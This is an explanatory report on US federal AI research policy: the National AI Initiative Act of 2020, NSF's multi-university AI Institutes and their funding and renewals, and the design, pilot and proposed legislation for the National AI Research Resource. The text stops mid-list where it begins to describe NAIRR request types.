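# The National AI Research Institutes and the National AI Research Resource

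## The 2020 law and the national AI research plan

The National AI Research Institutes and the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) are two large US government programs for artificial intelligence research at universities. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds most academic computer science in the country, leads both. An AI Institute is a research center that spans several universities, typically with about $20 million over five years. The money pays professors, postdocs and students to work on questions within the institute's theme. Instead of money, NAIRR gives researchers time on supercomputers and cloud services, and access to data sets and AI models, for projects they have designed and staffed themselves. An institute could pay a doctoral student's stipend while NAIRR supplies the graphics processors she uses to train her model.

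Both programs have a basis in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 (the 2020 Act). Congress attached it to the yearly defense bill, which President Donald Trump vetoed for reasons unrelated to AI research. The act took effect on January 1, 2021, when the Senate completed the override of his veto. Congress wrote a grant program into law for the institutes but ordered only a study for NAIRR.

### What the Act set up

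The Act appears in the U.S. Code (2020) under the title *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*. Section 5101 requires the president to establish an overarching "Initiative" to keep the United States ahead in AI research, lead the world in trustworthy AI, prepare the workforce, and coordinate the AI work of civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The Initiative ends on January 1, 2031.

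On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in non-statutory documents. The order uses the 2020 Act's definition of AI for the new term, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. NSF's current overview page, *Super Intelligence*, therefore covers the same programs as before, and the two program names on it still contain "AI".

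Section 5102 requires the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science office, to set up a National AI Initiative Office. This secretariat supports the committees that the Act creates, acts as the contact point for agencies, companies and universities, and runs public outreach.

An interagency committee under section 5103 does the actual coordinating. The OSTP director co-chairs it with an official from the Department of Commerce, NSF or the Department of Energy, and the second chair rotates every year. The committee must write the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan (the Strategic Plan). Each year it must also propose a joint AI budget to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that assembles the president's budget request. Within 90 days of that request, it must send Congress a report that breaks down AI spending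 by agency and describes the AI Institutes. The committee has no power to move money. Its members can argue that NSF should get more and another agency less, but the budget office and Congress can ignore them.

Under Section 5104, the Secretary of Commerce appoints a National AI Advisory Committee with members from universities, companies, nonprofits and federal laboratories. Its assigned questions include whether the Strategic Plan is helping to maintain American leadership.

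### The institutes: a running program becomes law

NSF announced the first AI Institutes in August 2020, about four months before the Act took effect. Section 5201 therefore wrote an existing program into law, and most of it reads like grant program rules.

An institute may focus on an economic or social sector, such as health, agriculture or energy, in which case it must also study the ethical, societal, safety and security implications of using AI there. It may instead focus on a problem that cuts across AI, such as trustworthiness or foundational science. Every institute must have partners from public and private organizations, do its research across several institutions, and teach and train people as well as publish. The first award lasts five years. An institute can then apply for further five-year periods, and the agency judges each application on merit. All awardees and subawardees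 must be in the United States.

The head of any agency, not just NSF, may fund an institute, alone or jointly with other agencies, if the institute is chosen through competitive peer review and does not needlessly duplicate an existing one. NSF is specifically responsible for linking all the institutes in a network, which Congress named the "Artificial Intelligence Leadership Network".

The permitted uses of an institute's award include "providing or brokering access to computing resources" for its research goals. Congress evidently saw that paid researchers would get stuck without computers. But the clause only permits this spending, and the money comes out of the same award that pays the institute's people.

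### NAIRR: an order to study

Congress defined NAIRR in section 5106 as a system that gives researchers and students in all scientific fields access to computing located with AI-ready public data sets, along with educational tools and user support. The users are meant to include biologists and economists as much as computer scientists.

The section requires the NSF director, together with OSTP, to set up a Task Force to investigate the "feasibility and advisability" of NAIRR and propose a roadmap, but it does not require anyone to build NAIRR. The Task Force was to have 12 members: four from the interagency committee (including the two co-chairs from OSTP and NSF), four from universities and four from private organizations. Their roadmap had to name an agency or organization to run NAIRR and explain how that body would govern the resource and allocate its capacity. It also had to cover, among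 other things, what prevents researchers from getting good government data sets, how NAIRR would affect privacy and civil rights, and how to sustain it with federal money and private partners.

The law gave the co-chairs 120 days from enactment to appoint the Task Force's members. The Task Force then had 12 months to deliver an interim report and six more to deliver a final one, and would dissolve 90 days after that. The White House announced the group on June 10, 2021, around six weeks after the appointment deadline, in *The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force*. The Task Force released its final report in January 2023.

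Section 5401, on NSF's own AI research and education, also matters for NAIRR, though it doesn't mention NAIRR. It requires the NSF director to "ensure adequate access to research and education infrastructure" for AI, which may include new computing resources and deals with companies for cloud computing. This requirement is broad enough to cover much of what NAIRR now does, and it probably made it easier for NSF to launch a trial version in January 2024 without waiting for Congress to establish NAIRR by law. But it is a weaker basis than the institutes have, because a future NSF director could satisfy section 5401 in some other way and drop NAIRR.

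### Authorization is not money

The 2020 Act is an authorization, a law that establishes a program and often names the sums that Congress may later provide for it. The money itself comes from a separate law, an appropriation, which Congress normally passes every year.

Section 5401 authorizes $868 million for NSF's AI research and education in fiscal year 2021, rising each year to about $1.06 billion in fiscal year 2025, for a five-year total of roughly $4.8 billion. The law authorizes less for the Department of Energy's AI research program, from $200 million to about $262 million a year. Section 5301 of the *National AI Initiative Act* (2021) authorizes $64 million to about $94 million a year for AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

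These figures authorize spending but do not provide the money. NSF says it invests over $700 million a year in AI. If the total is close to $700 million, it is less than the Act authorized even for the first year, though the size of the gap is uncertain because the two figures may not count quite the same activities. The section on the institutes contains no sum and makes awards "subject to the availability of funds appropriated for this purpose". The section on NAIRR contains no sum either, which makes sense because it called for a study, but this left the resource without even a funding target.

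The authorized sums also stop with fiscal year 2025. Congress can keep appropriating money for a program after its authorization has lapsed, and often does, but the Act no longer specifies how much NSF's AI research should receive.

### The Strategic Plan

The Strategic Plan is older than the Act. The National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy across agencies, published the first version in October 2016, under President Barack Obama. It contained seven strategies. The Trump administration kept all seven in June 2019 and added an eighth, and the Biden administration kept those eight in May 2023 and added a ninth. In shortened form they are:

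1. Make long-term investments in AI research.
2. Develop effective methods for people and AI systems to work together.
3. Understand and address the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI.
4. Ensure that AI systems are safe and secure.
5. Develop shared public data sets and environments for training and testing AI.
6. Measure and evaluate AI through standards and benchmarks.
7. Better understand the country's need for AI researchers.
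8. Expand public-private partnerships (added in 2019).
9. Take a principled and coordinated approach to international collaboration (added in 2023).

The plan changed little across three administrations from two parties, surely in part because its strategies are so general that few people would object to any of them. The eighth strategy is the most relevant to how NAIRR works in practice, since companies supply some of its computing and models.

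The idea of a shared resource developed under the plan's fifth strategy. In the 2016 plan, this strategy was mainly about data. The plan argued that the quality of training data strongly affects how well AI performs, and it called on agencies to open up data sets, test environments and open-source software. It treated computing hardware mostly as a subject for research, under the first strategy. The 2019 plan kept the emphasis on access to data. An executive order that February addressed access to computing, telling NSF, the Department of Energy and several other agencies to give AI projects priority on their high-performance computers where appropriate. By 2023, shared large-scale computing had its own heading under the fifth strategy, and the plan could cite the Task Force's final report, published four months earlier.

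The Act had pushed in this direction. Section 5103 lists data sets and "computing, networking, and data facilities" as separate items that the Strategic Plan must cover. The plan must also address support for the network of AI Institutes. So on paper, the plan is the one place where the government has to consider both programs together.

The value of this is debatable, because the plan is a statement of intent that provides no money and doesn't require agencies to fund anything in particular. The first version stated explicitly that agencies would continue to choose their own research according to their missions and budgets. An NSF official can still cite the plan to justify a new program, and a budget examiner can ask why a proposal falls outside it.

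### A new plan, overdue

Section 5103 gave the interagency committee two years from January 1, 2021 to develop a strategic plan, and requires an update at least every three years. The first version under the Act came out in May 2023, almost five months late. Counting from that version, the next update was due by May 2026.

The government began work on a successor and asked the public for comments in April 2025. In July 2025 the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, a much broader policy document. The White House site *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* divides it into innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The Action Plan's many recommendations included a new Strategic Plan, led by OSTP.

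More than a year later, the new Strategic Plan had not come out. In August 2026 Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, wrote that OSTP still owed an AI plan and expected it to settle the government's position on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. This is almost certainly the Strategic Plan, because the AI Action Plan requests a new one in its passage on open models. If so, the update deadline has passed without an update. No release had been reported by early December 2026, so the new plan was most likely still outstanding.

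The AI Action Plan is a poor candidate for the update because it calls for a new Strategic Plan as a separate piece of work. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August 2026, does not fit either. OSTP wrote it to meet a different requirement, in the CHIPS and Science Act, which calls for such a strategy after each National Security Strategy. It covers military capability and homeland defense. It names AI and autonomy as one of 15 critical technology areas but offers no guidance on what NSF should do for university researchers.

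The Act sets no penalty for missing a deadline, and grants continue when a plan is late. The White House can also steer research spending in other ways, such as its yearly memorandum on research priorities, which is called NSTM-5 for fiscal year 2028. But each memorandum covers only one budget year, while an AI Institute runs for five years and a supercomputer takes years to plan and build. For projects that long, the most recent plan under the Act is still the one the Biden administration published in May 2023, eight months before NSF launched the NAIRR pilot.

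## How the research institutes are funded, renewed and supplied with computing

An AI Institute starts with a solicitation, a public call in which NSF sets the rules for applying and names the themes that proposals must address. The most recent call, which NSF (2023) published in August 2023, had three themes: astronomy, materials research, and "strengthening AI". The third covered systems that understand the concepts they work with, change their behavior when a non-expert corrects them, and act in line with human intentions. In every theme, applicants had to promise new AI methods as well as results in a field where AI is used, so astronomers who only wanted to run existing software on telescope images would not have qualified.

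### Winning an award

The competition is slow. For the materials and strengthening themes, teams submitted preliminary proposals by January 2024 and full proposals by May. NSF's response to a preliminary proposal is only advice, so a discouraged team can still submit a full one. NSF planned to question the finalists that November and December at "reverse site visits", where the team travels to the reviewers. The awards were due to start in June 2025, about 17 months after the first deadline.

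A university may lead at most two preliminary proposals per call, and a researcher may be a senior member of only one. Applicants may not promise to contribute their own university's funds, which presumably keeps rich universities from outbidding poorer ones.

Each winner receives between $16 million and $20 million over four to five years, or about $4 million a year. The award is a cooperative agreement, under which NSF staff are more closely involved than with an ordinary grant. The lead university receives the award and passes shares to its partners. Each institute must have a managing director or project manager who is not the lead scientist, and an outside advisory board.

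The institutes receive their money in stages. HigherGov, a database of federal awards, lists a first commitment of $4.8 million to AI4OPT, an institute for mathematical optimization at Georgia Tech, and a later total of $19.7 million. Institutes report to NSF every year, and NSF can also call in outside reviewers, so a five-year award is not completely secure. According to PRIA's *NSF Judges AI Institute's Funding Renewal Fate* (2025), an automated summary of the official notice, NSF scheduled a three-day panel in June 2025 to examine the progress of TILOS, another optimization institute, and advise on its further funding.

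### What the partners pay and what they get

Other federal agencies, companies and a private foundation cover part of the cost. Under the 2023 call, the agencies helped review the proposals and could then add money to the ones that suited their missions, without having committed any in advance.

Capital One and Intel agreed to give NSF unrestricted annual donations. Neither company could see any proposals until peer review was over. NSF could then show them the proposals still under consideration, along with anonymous reviews, and hear their views before making the final choice itself. A company could not take part in proposals to a theme it was funding.

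In return, the company gets a free, non-exclusive license to inventions and software from the institute it helps fund. It may also send researchers to work there if the institute agrees. These rules protect NSF's independence fairly well, but a competitor of Intel might hesitate to share ideas with an institute whose inventions Intel can use for free. Applicants to the strengthening theme could refuse money from a particular partner by attaching a one-sentence statement.

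The Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics and basic science, offered to pay half the cost of each astronomy institute, up to $10 million, through a separate award on its own terms.

### From seven institutes to 29

NSF funded seven institutes in 2020 and 11 in 2021, according to Nextgov's *NSF Adds 11 New AI Research Institutes to Its Collaborative, Nationwide Network* (2021). Accenture, Amazon, Google and Intel joined as funders with the 2021 group. Seven more institutes followed in May 2023, according to NSF AIVO, the network's coordinating office.

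| Year | New institutes | Total started | Partners include |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7 | 7 | Department of Agriculture |
| 2021 | 11 | 18 | Departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security and Transportation; Accenture, Amazon, Google, Intel |
| 2023 | 7 | 25 | Department of Agriculture, IBM |
| 2024 | 2 | 27 | Simons Foundation |
| 2025 | 2 | 29 | Capital One, Intel |

The usual figure of 29 institutes includes every institute that NSF and its partners have ever started, even one that has lost its funding. At about $20 million each, the first awards alone total roughly $580 million, spread over a decade and several funders. The last two rounds together added only four institutes.

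### The July 2025 round

In July 2025 NSF announced $100 million, with Capital One and Intel, for five institutes and a coordinating hub. Only two of the five were new:

- The AI-Materials Institute (AI-MI) at Cornell University is building an online portal that combines language models with experimental data, simulations and scientific papers, to speed up the search for new materials.
- The AI Research Institute on Interaction for AI Assistants (ARIA) at Brown University works on assistants that are safer and adapt better to the individual user.

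The other three belonged to the 2020 group and received a second award:

- The Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning (IFML) at the University of Texas at Austin has worked on diffusion models, the method behind many image generators. It plans to extend generative AI to protein engineering and medical imaging.
- The Institute for Student-AI Teaming (iSAT) at the University of Colorado Boulder built two AI partners that help groups of pupils discuss and reason together. The tools and the institute's lessons about AI have reached over 6,000 pupils and teachers in middle schools.
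- The Molecule Maker Lab Institute (MMLI) at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign uses AI to design and make molecules, including candidate drugs.

The University of California, Davis, runs the hub, the AI Institutes Virtual Organization (AIVO). AIVO grew out of a 2022 trial. It organizes events and partnerships and provides networking tools, so it does much of the linking that the 2020 Act assigns to NSF.

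Most of the round kept existing teams going, so NSF somewhat overstated the network's growth when it presented the round that way. NSF announced two new institutes, fewer than the 2023 call had planned, which was one materials institute and at least two in the strengthening theme, funds permitting.

### Renewal

Several institutes have now won the second five-year period that the 2020 Act allows, and have announced it on their universities' websites.

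AI4OPT, which began in 2021, won $20 million to run through 2031 (Tang, 2026, *NSF Awards $20M to USC and Collaborators to Renew AI Institute*). Its first phase produced more than 250 publications and 12 technology transfers. The second will apply AI to problems such as running a power grid, where conditions can change faster than traditional methods can compute a good response. The University of Southern California (USC) will get $5.6 million, more than double its earlier share, though the total award has hardly changed. Its share probably grew because the team is smaller. The first award included six universities, according to USC Viterbi's *USC Collaborates in $20M NSF Institute to Push New Frontiers in AI* (2021), while AI4OPT now describes a community of three.

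The Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI), a physics institute at MIT that dates from 2020, received more annual funding when NSF renewed it. MIT News' *NSF renews support for MIT-led AI and physics institute* reports an increase from $4 million to $4.98 million a year, or $24.9 million over five years. That is more than the maximum for new institutes in the 2023 call. IAIFI says its researchers have published over 300 peer-reviewed papers. Boston University is joining the four universities already in the collaboration.

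A third renewal went to AI-ALOE, a Georgia Tech institute for adult learning that started in 2021. It received $18.4 million through 2031 (Johnson, 2026, *$18.4M NSF Renewal Expands AI-ALOE's Mission*). Its teaching tools have reached more than 50,000 learners in over 500 courses, and the institute expects to reach as many as 370,000 by the end of the second phase.

These announcements come from the winners, and each lists the achievements its university is proudest of. They don't show which ones persuaded the reviewers, or whether an institute with fewer papers and more students would have done just as well.

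At least four of the seven institutes from 2020 have a second award: IFML, iSAT, MMLI and IAIFI. NSF turned down one, the weather institute AI2ES. The other two, at the University of Illinois and UC Davis, work on farming and food. The Department of Agriculture paid for their first awards, and it is unclear whether either has been renewed.

Teams that don't already have an institute currently cannot apply for one. In November 2026, NSF's program page still listed only the themes for fiscal years 2024 and 2025, with no new competition. The network cannot grow unless NSF publishes another call.

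### The closure of AI2ES

The AI Institute for Research on Trustworthy AI in Weather, Climate, and Coastal Oceanography (AI2ES) brought together seven universities, led by the University of Oklahoma. Its researchers worked on problems such as predicting hail and hurricanes. Another project helps rescuers save sea turtles. The institute's director, Amy McGovern, told the public radio station WRVO (2025) that the project also saves hundreds of thousands of dollars by shortening the closures of a bay. The institute had received $20 million and was expecting $20 million more when NSF emailed her in June 2025 that it would not renew the funding. Weeks later, NSF announced second awards for three other institutes that had started in the same year as AI2ES.

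McGovern's main objection, reported in FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding*, was that the decision "destroys AI2ES" because smaller grants to one or two researchers can't get people from seven universities to work together. She also asked who would now train the students.

Philippe Tissot, who co-led the institute from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, said the award had supported roughly 50 students at his university alone, ten of them from a community college. Universities of that size rarely get large research grants, so his may find the money harder to replace than Oklahoma will. Alan Gerard, a retired government meteorologist, said the weather service may have to rely more on private companies for AI forecasting.

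NSF did not explain the decision or address what McGovern and Tissot had said. A spokesperson thanked the early institutes for their "groundbreaking work", called the program a key part of the administration's AI strategy, and said that "additional award actions remain possible, subject to appropriations." NSF did renew IAIFI the following June.

There are at least three possible reasons. AI2ES may have lost the renewal competition on merit, NSF may have run short of money, or the institute's subject may have counted against it. FedScoop noted that the administration was cutting back NSF grants and had proposed closing the research office of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the weather service's parent agency. The first reason seems the least consistent with the public record, because NSF had earlier cited the institute's work on trustworthy AI as an example of the program's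 achievements. But public praise is weak evidence of what reviewers write in private, and nothing published settles the question.

NSF gave AI2ES a one-year "no-cost extension" to spend what was left of the first award. That year should have ended by autumn 2026.

### Where the computing comes from

An institute may spend its award on computing, but the award leaves little room for it. AI2ES had about $4 million a year for seven universities, an average of less than $600,000 each. That money had to cover students, postdocs, professors' time and overhead. A single server with eight high-end graphics processors can cost several hundred thousand dollars, so an institute that bought many of them would have to employ far fewer people.

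Institutes therefore look for computing elsewhere. Some can use their universities' machines. The University of Texas at Austin, home of IFML, announced a cluster of 600 Nvidia H100 graphics processors for generative AI research in January 2024, but few universities can afford anything similar. NSF also pays for national supercomputers, which researchers across the country can apply to use for free. Companies that fund a theme may offer its institutes software, data sets or computing, which the institutes can decline. In August 2026 NSF announced State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, a program separate from the institutes that is meant to widen researchers' access to computing through partnerships with state and local governments.

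The remaining source is NAIRR, which grants machine time or service credits, called allocations. NSF does not appear to reserve part of NAIRR for the institutes or give them priority, so their researchers seem to apply like everyone else. This is a little odd, given that NSF leads both programs and has already put each institute through a long peer review. But a reserved share would leave less for researchers outside the network, many of whom have no $20 million award to draw on.

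### A pest-identification model

The AI Institute for Resilient Agriculture is an example of the two programs working together. It started in 2021 at Iowa State University, with money from the Department of Agriculture, and develops AI tools for crop breeding and farming. Its researchers used NAIRR computers to train a model that identifies pests on more than 134 million image-text pairs.

Each pair consists of a photograph and a short description, such as the species' name. A model of this kind typically learns to convert images and text into lists of numbers, so that the numbers for a photograph of a beetle are close to those for the beetle's name and far from those for the names of other insects. To identify a new photograph, the model finds the name whose numbers are closest. This works only if the model has been trained on very many examples, because a harmful insect and a harmless relative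 can look almost the same.

The institute supplied the research question, the data, and the people who wrote the training code and could judge whether the model's answers made sense to an entomologist. NAIRR supplied the graphics processors, many of which had to work in parallel to pass a huge number of photographs through the model and adjust it after each batch. Without NAIRR, the researchers would have needed time on another shared machine or had to pay for computing from the budget that covers their salaries.

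## How the shared research resource was designed, funded and given permanent management

After 18 months and 11 public meetings, the Task Force that Congress had ordered to study NAIRR concluded that the country should build it. Its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), mostly covers how to build it and puts the cost at about $2.6 billion over six years. NSF started without this money, and NAIRR still depends heavily on existing federal programs and donations.

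### The Task Force's design

The Task Force gave NAIRR four goals: to spur innovation, increase the diversity of talent in AI, improve research capacity, and advance trustworthy AI. Its members worried that the computing and data needed for much AI research had become concentrated in large companies, national laboratories and wealthy universities.

The simplest arrangement would have been to let one agency run everything. The members rejected this because the agency would probably concentrate on its own mission and neglect researchers funded by others. They instead copied the way the government runs large physics facilities such as synchrotrons, where one agency maintains the central machine and partners help pay for the experimental stations around it. The plan for NAIRR divided the work as follows:

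- A home agency pays for the operator and hosts a program office of eight to ten federal staff. A majority of the Task Force chose NSF.
- A steering committee of senior officials from several agencies sets the direction, approves the choice of operator and decides whose machines and data to include.
- An independent operator from outside government runs the user portal, the help desk, training and much of the application process.
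- Resource providers, such as university supercomputing centers and cloud companies, run the machines. Federal agencies pay them through separate awards.

The design's weak point is funding, because Congress would have to fund the operator through NSF and the providers through several agencies. An agency could also leave the steering committee at one of the reviews held every three years.

Researchers would have two main ways to get an allocation. An agency could attach one to a research grant, or the researcher could apply to the operator. Staff would have two weeks to answer a request worth about $1,000, which is enough for a class for one semester. Expert panels would review larger requests every quarter. The grant route would have suited the AI Institutes, because NSF could have given an institute its computing along with its award.

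The Task Force also wanted the resource to have at least two zones. In NAIRR-Open, users would log in once to reach ordinary computing and public data. NAIRR-Secure would hold material such as health records and confidential government data, and only vetted researchers with approved projects could use it.

Access to protected data would follow the "Five Safes", a framework for handling sensitive information. In a study of hospital records, for example, reviewers would first approve the project (safe projects). The researchers would sign security agreements and take training (safe people), and would work only on a controlled platform (safe settings). Data managers would guard against anyone identifying the patients (safe data). Before a result left the platform, staff would check that it disclosed nothing confidential (safe outputs). The Task Force expected the open zone to start first, because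 the legal work on sensitive data takes longer.

### The $2.6 billion budget

Most of the money was for resource providers. Each provider would serve for up to six years, and a new group would join every two years, so about a third of the equipment would always be fairly new. Each group would cost $750 million, including hardware, staff, power and maintenance.

| Item | Calculation | Six-year total |
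|---|---|---|
| Resource providers | 3 × $750 million | $2.25 billion |
| Operator | $70 million + 5 × $60 million | $370 million |
| Outside evaluation | 6 × $5 million | $30 million |
| Total | | $2.65 billion |

The Task Force put the total at about $2.6 billion. Its summary listed $55–65 million a year for the operator, which is accurate for every year except the first, when startup costs would raise the figure to $70 million.

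The members started their estimate of computing costs from what one agency had spent on advanced computers between 2016 and 2021. Researchers had asked for more time than those machines could provide. Meeting the full demand of about 19,000 users would have cost over $1 billion, or roughly $53 million per 1,000 users.

At that rate, $2.25 billion would cover about 42,000 people. Yet the Task Force aimed to give 150,000 researchers and students 1,000 hours each on a machine with four graphics processors, or 4,000 GPU-hours per person. It presumably expected computing to get much cheaper. The estimate is therefore rough, and serving that many people could have cost much more.

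The budget could instead have supported 75,000 users and up to 120 teams a year working at the scale of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It would not have let universities keep up with the leading companies. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025) cites a reported cost of over $100 million to develop GPT-4. That is more than a quarter of the $375 million a year the Task Force wanted for all resource providers.

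At a House hearing in February 2024, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, suggested reserving part of NAIRR for a few very large projects each year. Representative Scott Franklin asked how Congress should judge whether $2.6 billion was the right amount. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, an NSF official who had co-chaired the Task Force, answered that the key signs of success would be how many underserved researchers the pilot reached and how varied their projects were. These are reasonable measures of success, but Congress can't use them to work out how much computing to buy.

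### A pilot without the money

The Task Force had suggested a small pilot to give researchers access to existing machines while the government built the full resource. The pilot was supposed to wind down in the second year, when NAIRR was due to become fully operational. NSF ran the pilot without the larger program that was meant to replace it.

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave NSF 90 days to start the pilot. NSF launched it in January 2024 and planned to run it for two years. McKenzie (2024) reported in *AI Research Advocates Seek to Democratize US Supercomputing Infrastructure* that the pilot ran on existing agency funds and services donated by companies and nonprofits.

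This allowed a quick start, but it left the pilot reliant on equipment that others could withdraw. Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was one of the pilot's first machines. The Department of Energy had planned to retire it at the end of 2023 and kept it running for several more months without additional funding. At the hearing, the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, pointed out that Summit would still shut down less than halfway through the pilot. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge replied that the department might help again if there was enough interest and support.

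Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Later that year, an NSF spokesman said the pilot was still operating, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. The revocation probably had little effect because the order had given NSF a deadline but no new money, and NSF still had its authority under the 2020 Act.

The new administration soon supported NAIRR itself. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), made three recommendations about it:

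- The pilot should help develop a financial market for computing, together with the White House science office and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Buyers of large amounts of computing often have to sign long contracts that universities can't afford. In a spot market, a laboratory could buy processor time at the current price when it needed some. In a forward market, it could fix the price of time it planned to use later.
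- The government should work with leading technology companies to offer researchers more private computing, models, data and software through the pilot.
- It should build the foundations for a "lean and sustainable" operation that could serve more researchers and educators.

None of these recommendations included a funding amount. Under the second, company donations would be a continuing part of NAIRR, whereas the Task Force had wanted the federal government to be the main sponsor.

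### The Operations Center

NSF acted on the third recommendation in September 2025 with a call for an operator, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). It offered a single award of up to $35 million over up to five years. The winner could not use the money to do its own research, buy or run the computers that researchers use, or hold competitions for new resource providers. A program office at NSF would supervise the work and review it after 24 months. A successful operator could apply for another five years.

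The pilot's original two years ended in January 2026, before NSF had received the full proposals, so the pilot kept running while NSF chose a winner. On September 1, 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) at the University of California, San Diego, announced that it had won the full $35 million. It runs the Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) at the University of Texas at Austin, whose director, Dan Stanzione, was a member of the Task Force that designed NAIRR.

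According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), the center must coordinate the resource providers, combine their computing, data and models into one service, and build a single national portal by adapting software that TACC already uses. It must also train and support users, set up a forum for their feedback, and gradually take over suitable functions from the pilot.

The award averages $7 million a year, less than an eighth of the $60 million that the Task Force wanted for its operator, but the two jobs differ. The Task Force's figure included $15 million each for research and technology development and for advisory boards, governance and other costs. It also assumed a much larger NAIRR.

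The Task Force budgeted $10 million a year for the portal and for connecting resources, and $15 million for training and user support. The Operations Center has to do both for only $7 million. But separately funded teams were still handling many of the pilot's daily operations when NSF issued its call, so the award doesn't cover the whole cost of running NAIRR. The award looks like enough to pay for coordination, a good website and a help desk. The center would probably need more money to take over everything those teams do, and NSF has said it may expand the center's responsibilities later if funds allow.

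NSF's total spending on NAIRR in fiscal years 2026 and 2027 is unclear, partly because the pilot draws on computing programs that also serve other users. A figure of $400 million in additional funding has circulated, but no budget document or appropriation confirms it.

The Operations Center also has a loose connection to the Genesis Mission, a program led by the Department of Energy, which Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. SDSC's deputy director, Ashley Atkins, said the center is "specifically aligned" with the mission because it gives researchers across the country access to computing, data and training. NSF's announcement of the center did not mention the mission. Atkins described a shared aim, and there is no sign that the mission funds NAIRR or helps run it.

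The two efforts could still complement each other. Taufer and colleagues made a similar point about FASST, an earlier Energy Department proposal for AI in science and security. They saw FASST as supporting deep research on the department's own problems, while NAIRR would serve researchers in every field.

### How much of the design exists

By late 2026 NSF had put most of the organization in place, but the large purchases had not followed.

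| Part of the 2023 design | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Home agency and program office | In place at NSF |
| Multi-agency steering committee | In place, but without powers set by law |
| Independent operator | In place since September 2026, with a much smaller budget |
| Outside resource providers | In place through donations and existing federal programs, without the $750 million purchases |
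| Single user portal | Pilot portal in use; the Operations Center is to build a new one |
| Open zone | In use through the pilot |
| Secure zone | Demonstration projects, but no full national service |
| Four advisory boards | User forum planned; no sign of the science, technology and ethics boards |
| Outside evaluator | No sign of one; NSF will review the operator after 24 months |
| Permanent law | A House committee has approved a bill |

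The steering committee is an example of how the design has shrunk. The Task Force wanted it to choose the providers and approve the operator's budget. In its 2025 call, NSF described the participating agencies as giving "input into the strategic direction" of NAIRR and called the pilot's governance "light-weight". This arrangement is easier to manage, but it gives other agencies less reason to put their own money into a program that NSF controls.

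### The CREATE AI Act

In July 2023, members of Congress from both parties introduced the first CREATE AI Act, which would establish NAIRR by law. The House Science Committee approved it in September 2024, but that Congress ended without passing it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced a new version in March 2025.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) follows much of the Task Force's design. NSF would have one year to establish NAIRR, with a program office of at least three full-time employees and an operator from outside government. The director of the White House science office would chair the steering committee. A "significant percentage" of the computing would have to go to projects on subjects such as privacy, ethics, safety and security.

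The bill as introduced would also require the program office to hold a competition to choose the operator. NSF has since held one, and it is not clear whether San Diego would have to compete again.

The bill does not specify an amount of funding. It would allow NAIRR to accept cash, services and property from private donors, and let federal agencies contribute resources or funding. NAIRR could also charge for access if it kept a free tier. The bill guarantees some free access, but how much would depend partly on what Congress appropriated.

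In April 2026 four senators, two from each party, introduced a Senate version, S. 4441. According to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the Senate bill also allows fees alongside a free tier. On June 25 the House Science Committee approved the House bill 29 to 0. The committee described the new text it adopted as making "conforming and technical changes", so the bill probably still relies on donations. The committee also added a requirement that NAIRR's resources work with one another.

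Supporters want a law mainly because NAIRR could otherwise disappear whenever NSF's priorities change. Taufer and colleagues add that buying chips once is not enough, because chips soon become obsolete and users continue to need training and support. They also argue that large technology companies have little incentive to give computing to people who might compete with them or test their models independently. Their paper represents the Computing Research Association (CRA), whose members would benefit from more federal money, but the argument about incentives is strong because a company can stop donating at any time and may be least generous to researchers who criticize its products.

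Chaouki Abdallah of Georgia Tech told the 2024 hearing how quickly costs can rise. An AI institute at his university budgeted $1,000 a month for ChatGPT, and one researcher used up a month's money in a day by switching to a more advanced version.

The House sponsors presented donations as a way to avoid "a massive new federal expenditure". This was a practical choice in 2025, when the administration was expected to seek large cuts to science agencies. Asking for $2.6 billion would have made the bill easy for opponents to attack. Relying on donations was also practical because companies already own much of the computing and many of the models that researchers want to use.

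But an unfunded law could hurt other research, because NSF might cut research grants to pay for researchers' computing. CRA, which supports NAIRR, warned in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) that NSF would have to take money from the rest of its budget to run NAIRR if Congress provided none. It doubted that donations could make up the difference and questioned whether maintaining NAIRR without federal support would be prudent.

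In September 2026, LegiScan's page on the House bill, *US HB2385*, still listed the June committee vote as the latest action. To become law, the bill would have to pass both chambers and get the president's signature before the current Congress ends at the turn of the year. Otherwise, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a third Congress.

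## How researchers get computing, data and models

Researchers apply to NAIRR through the pilot's website, and will probably do so until the Operations Center builds a new one. Universities, nonprofits, federal laboratories, and state, local and tribal agencies are eligible, as are startups and small businesses with a federal grant. According to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, applicants should already have funding for the research itself. This puts researchers without funding at a disadvantage.

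### Types of request

Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, describe the rules as they stood in September 2025. Every project must involve AI. Everyone who uses the allocation must be in the United States, though only some machines require US citizenship. There were four types of request:

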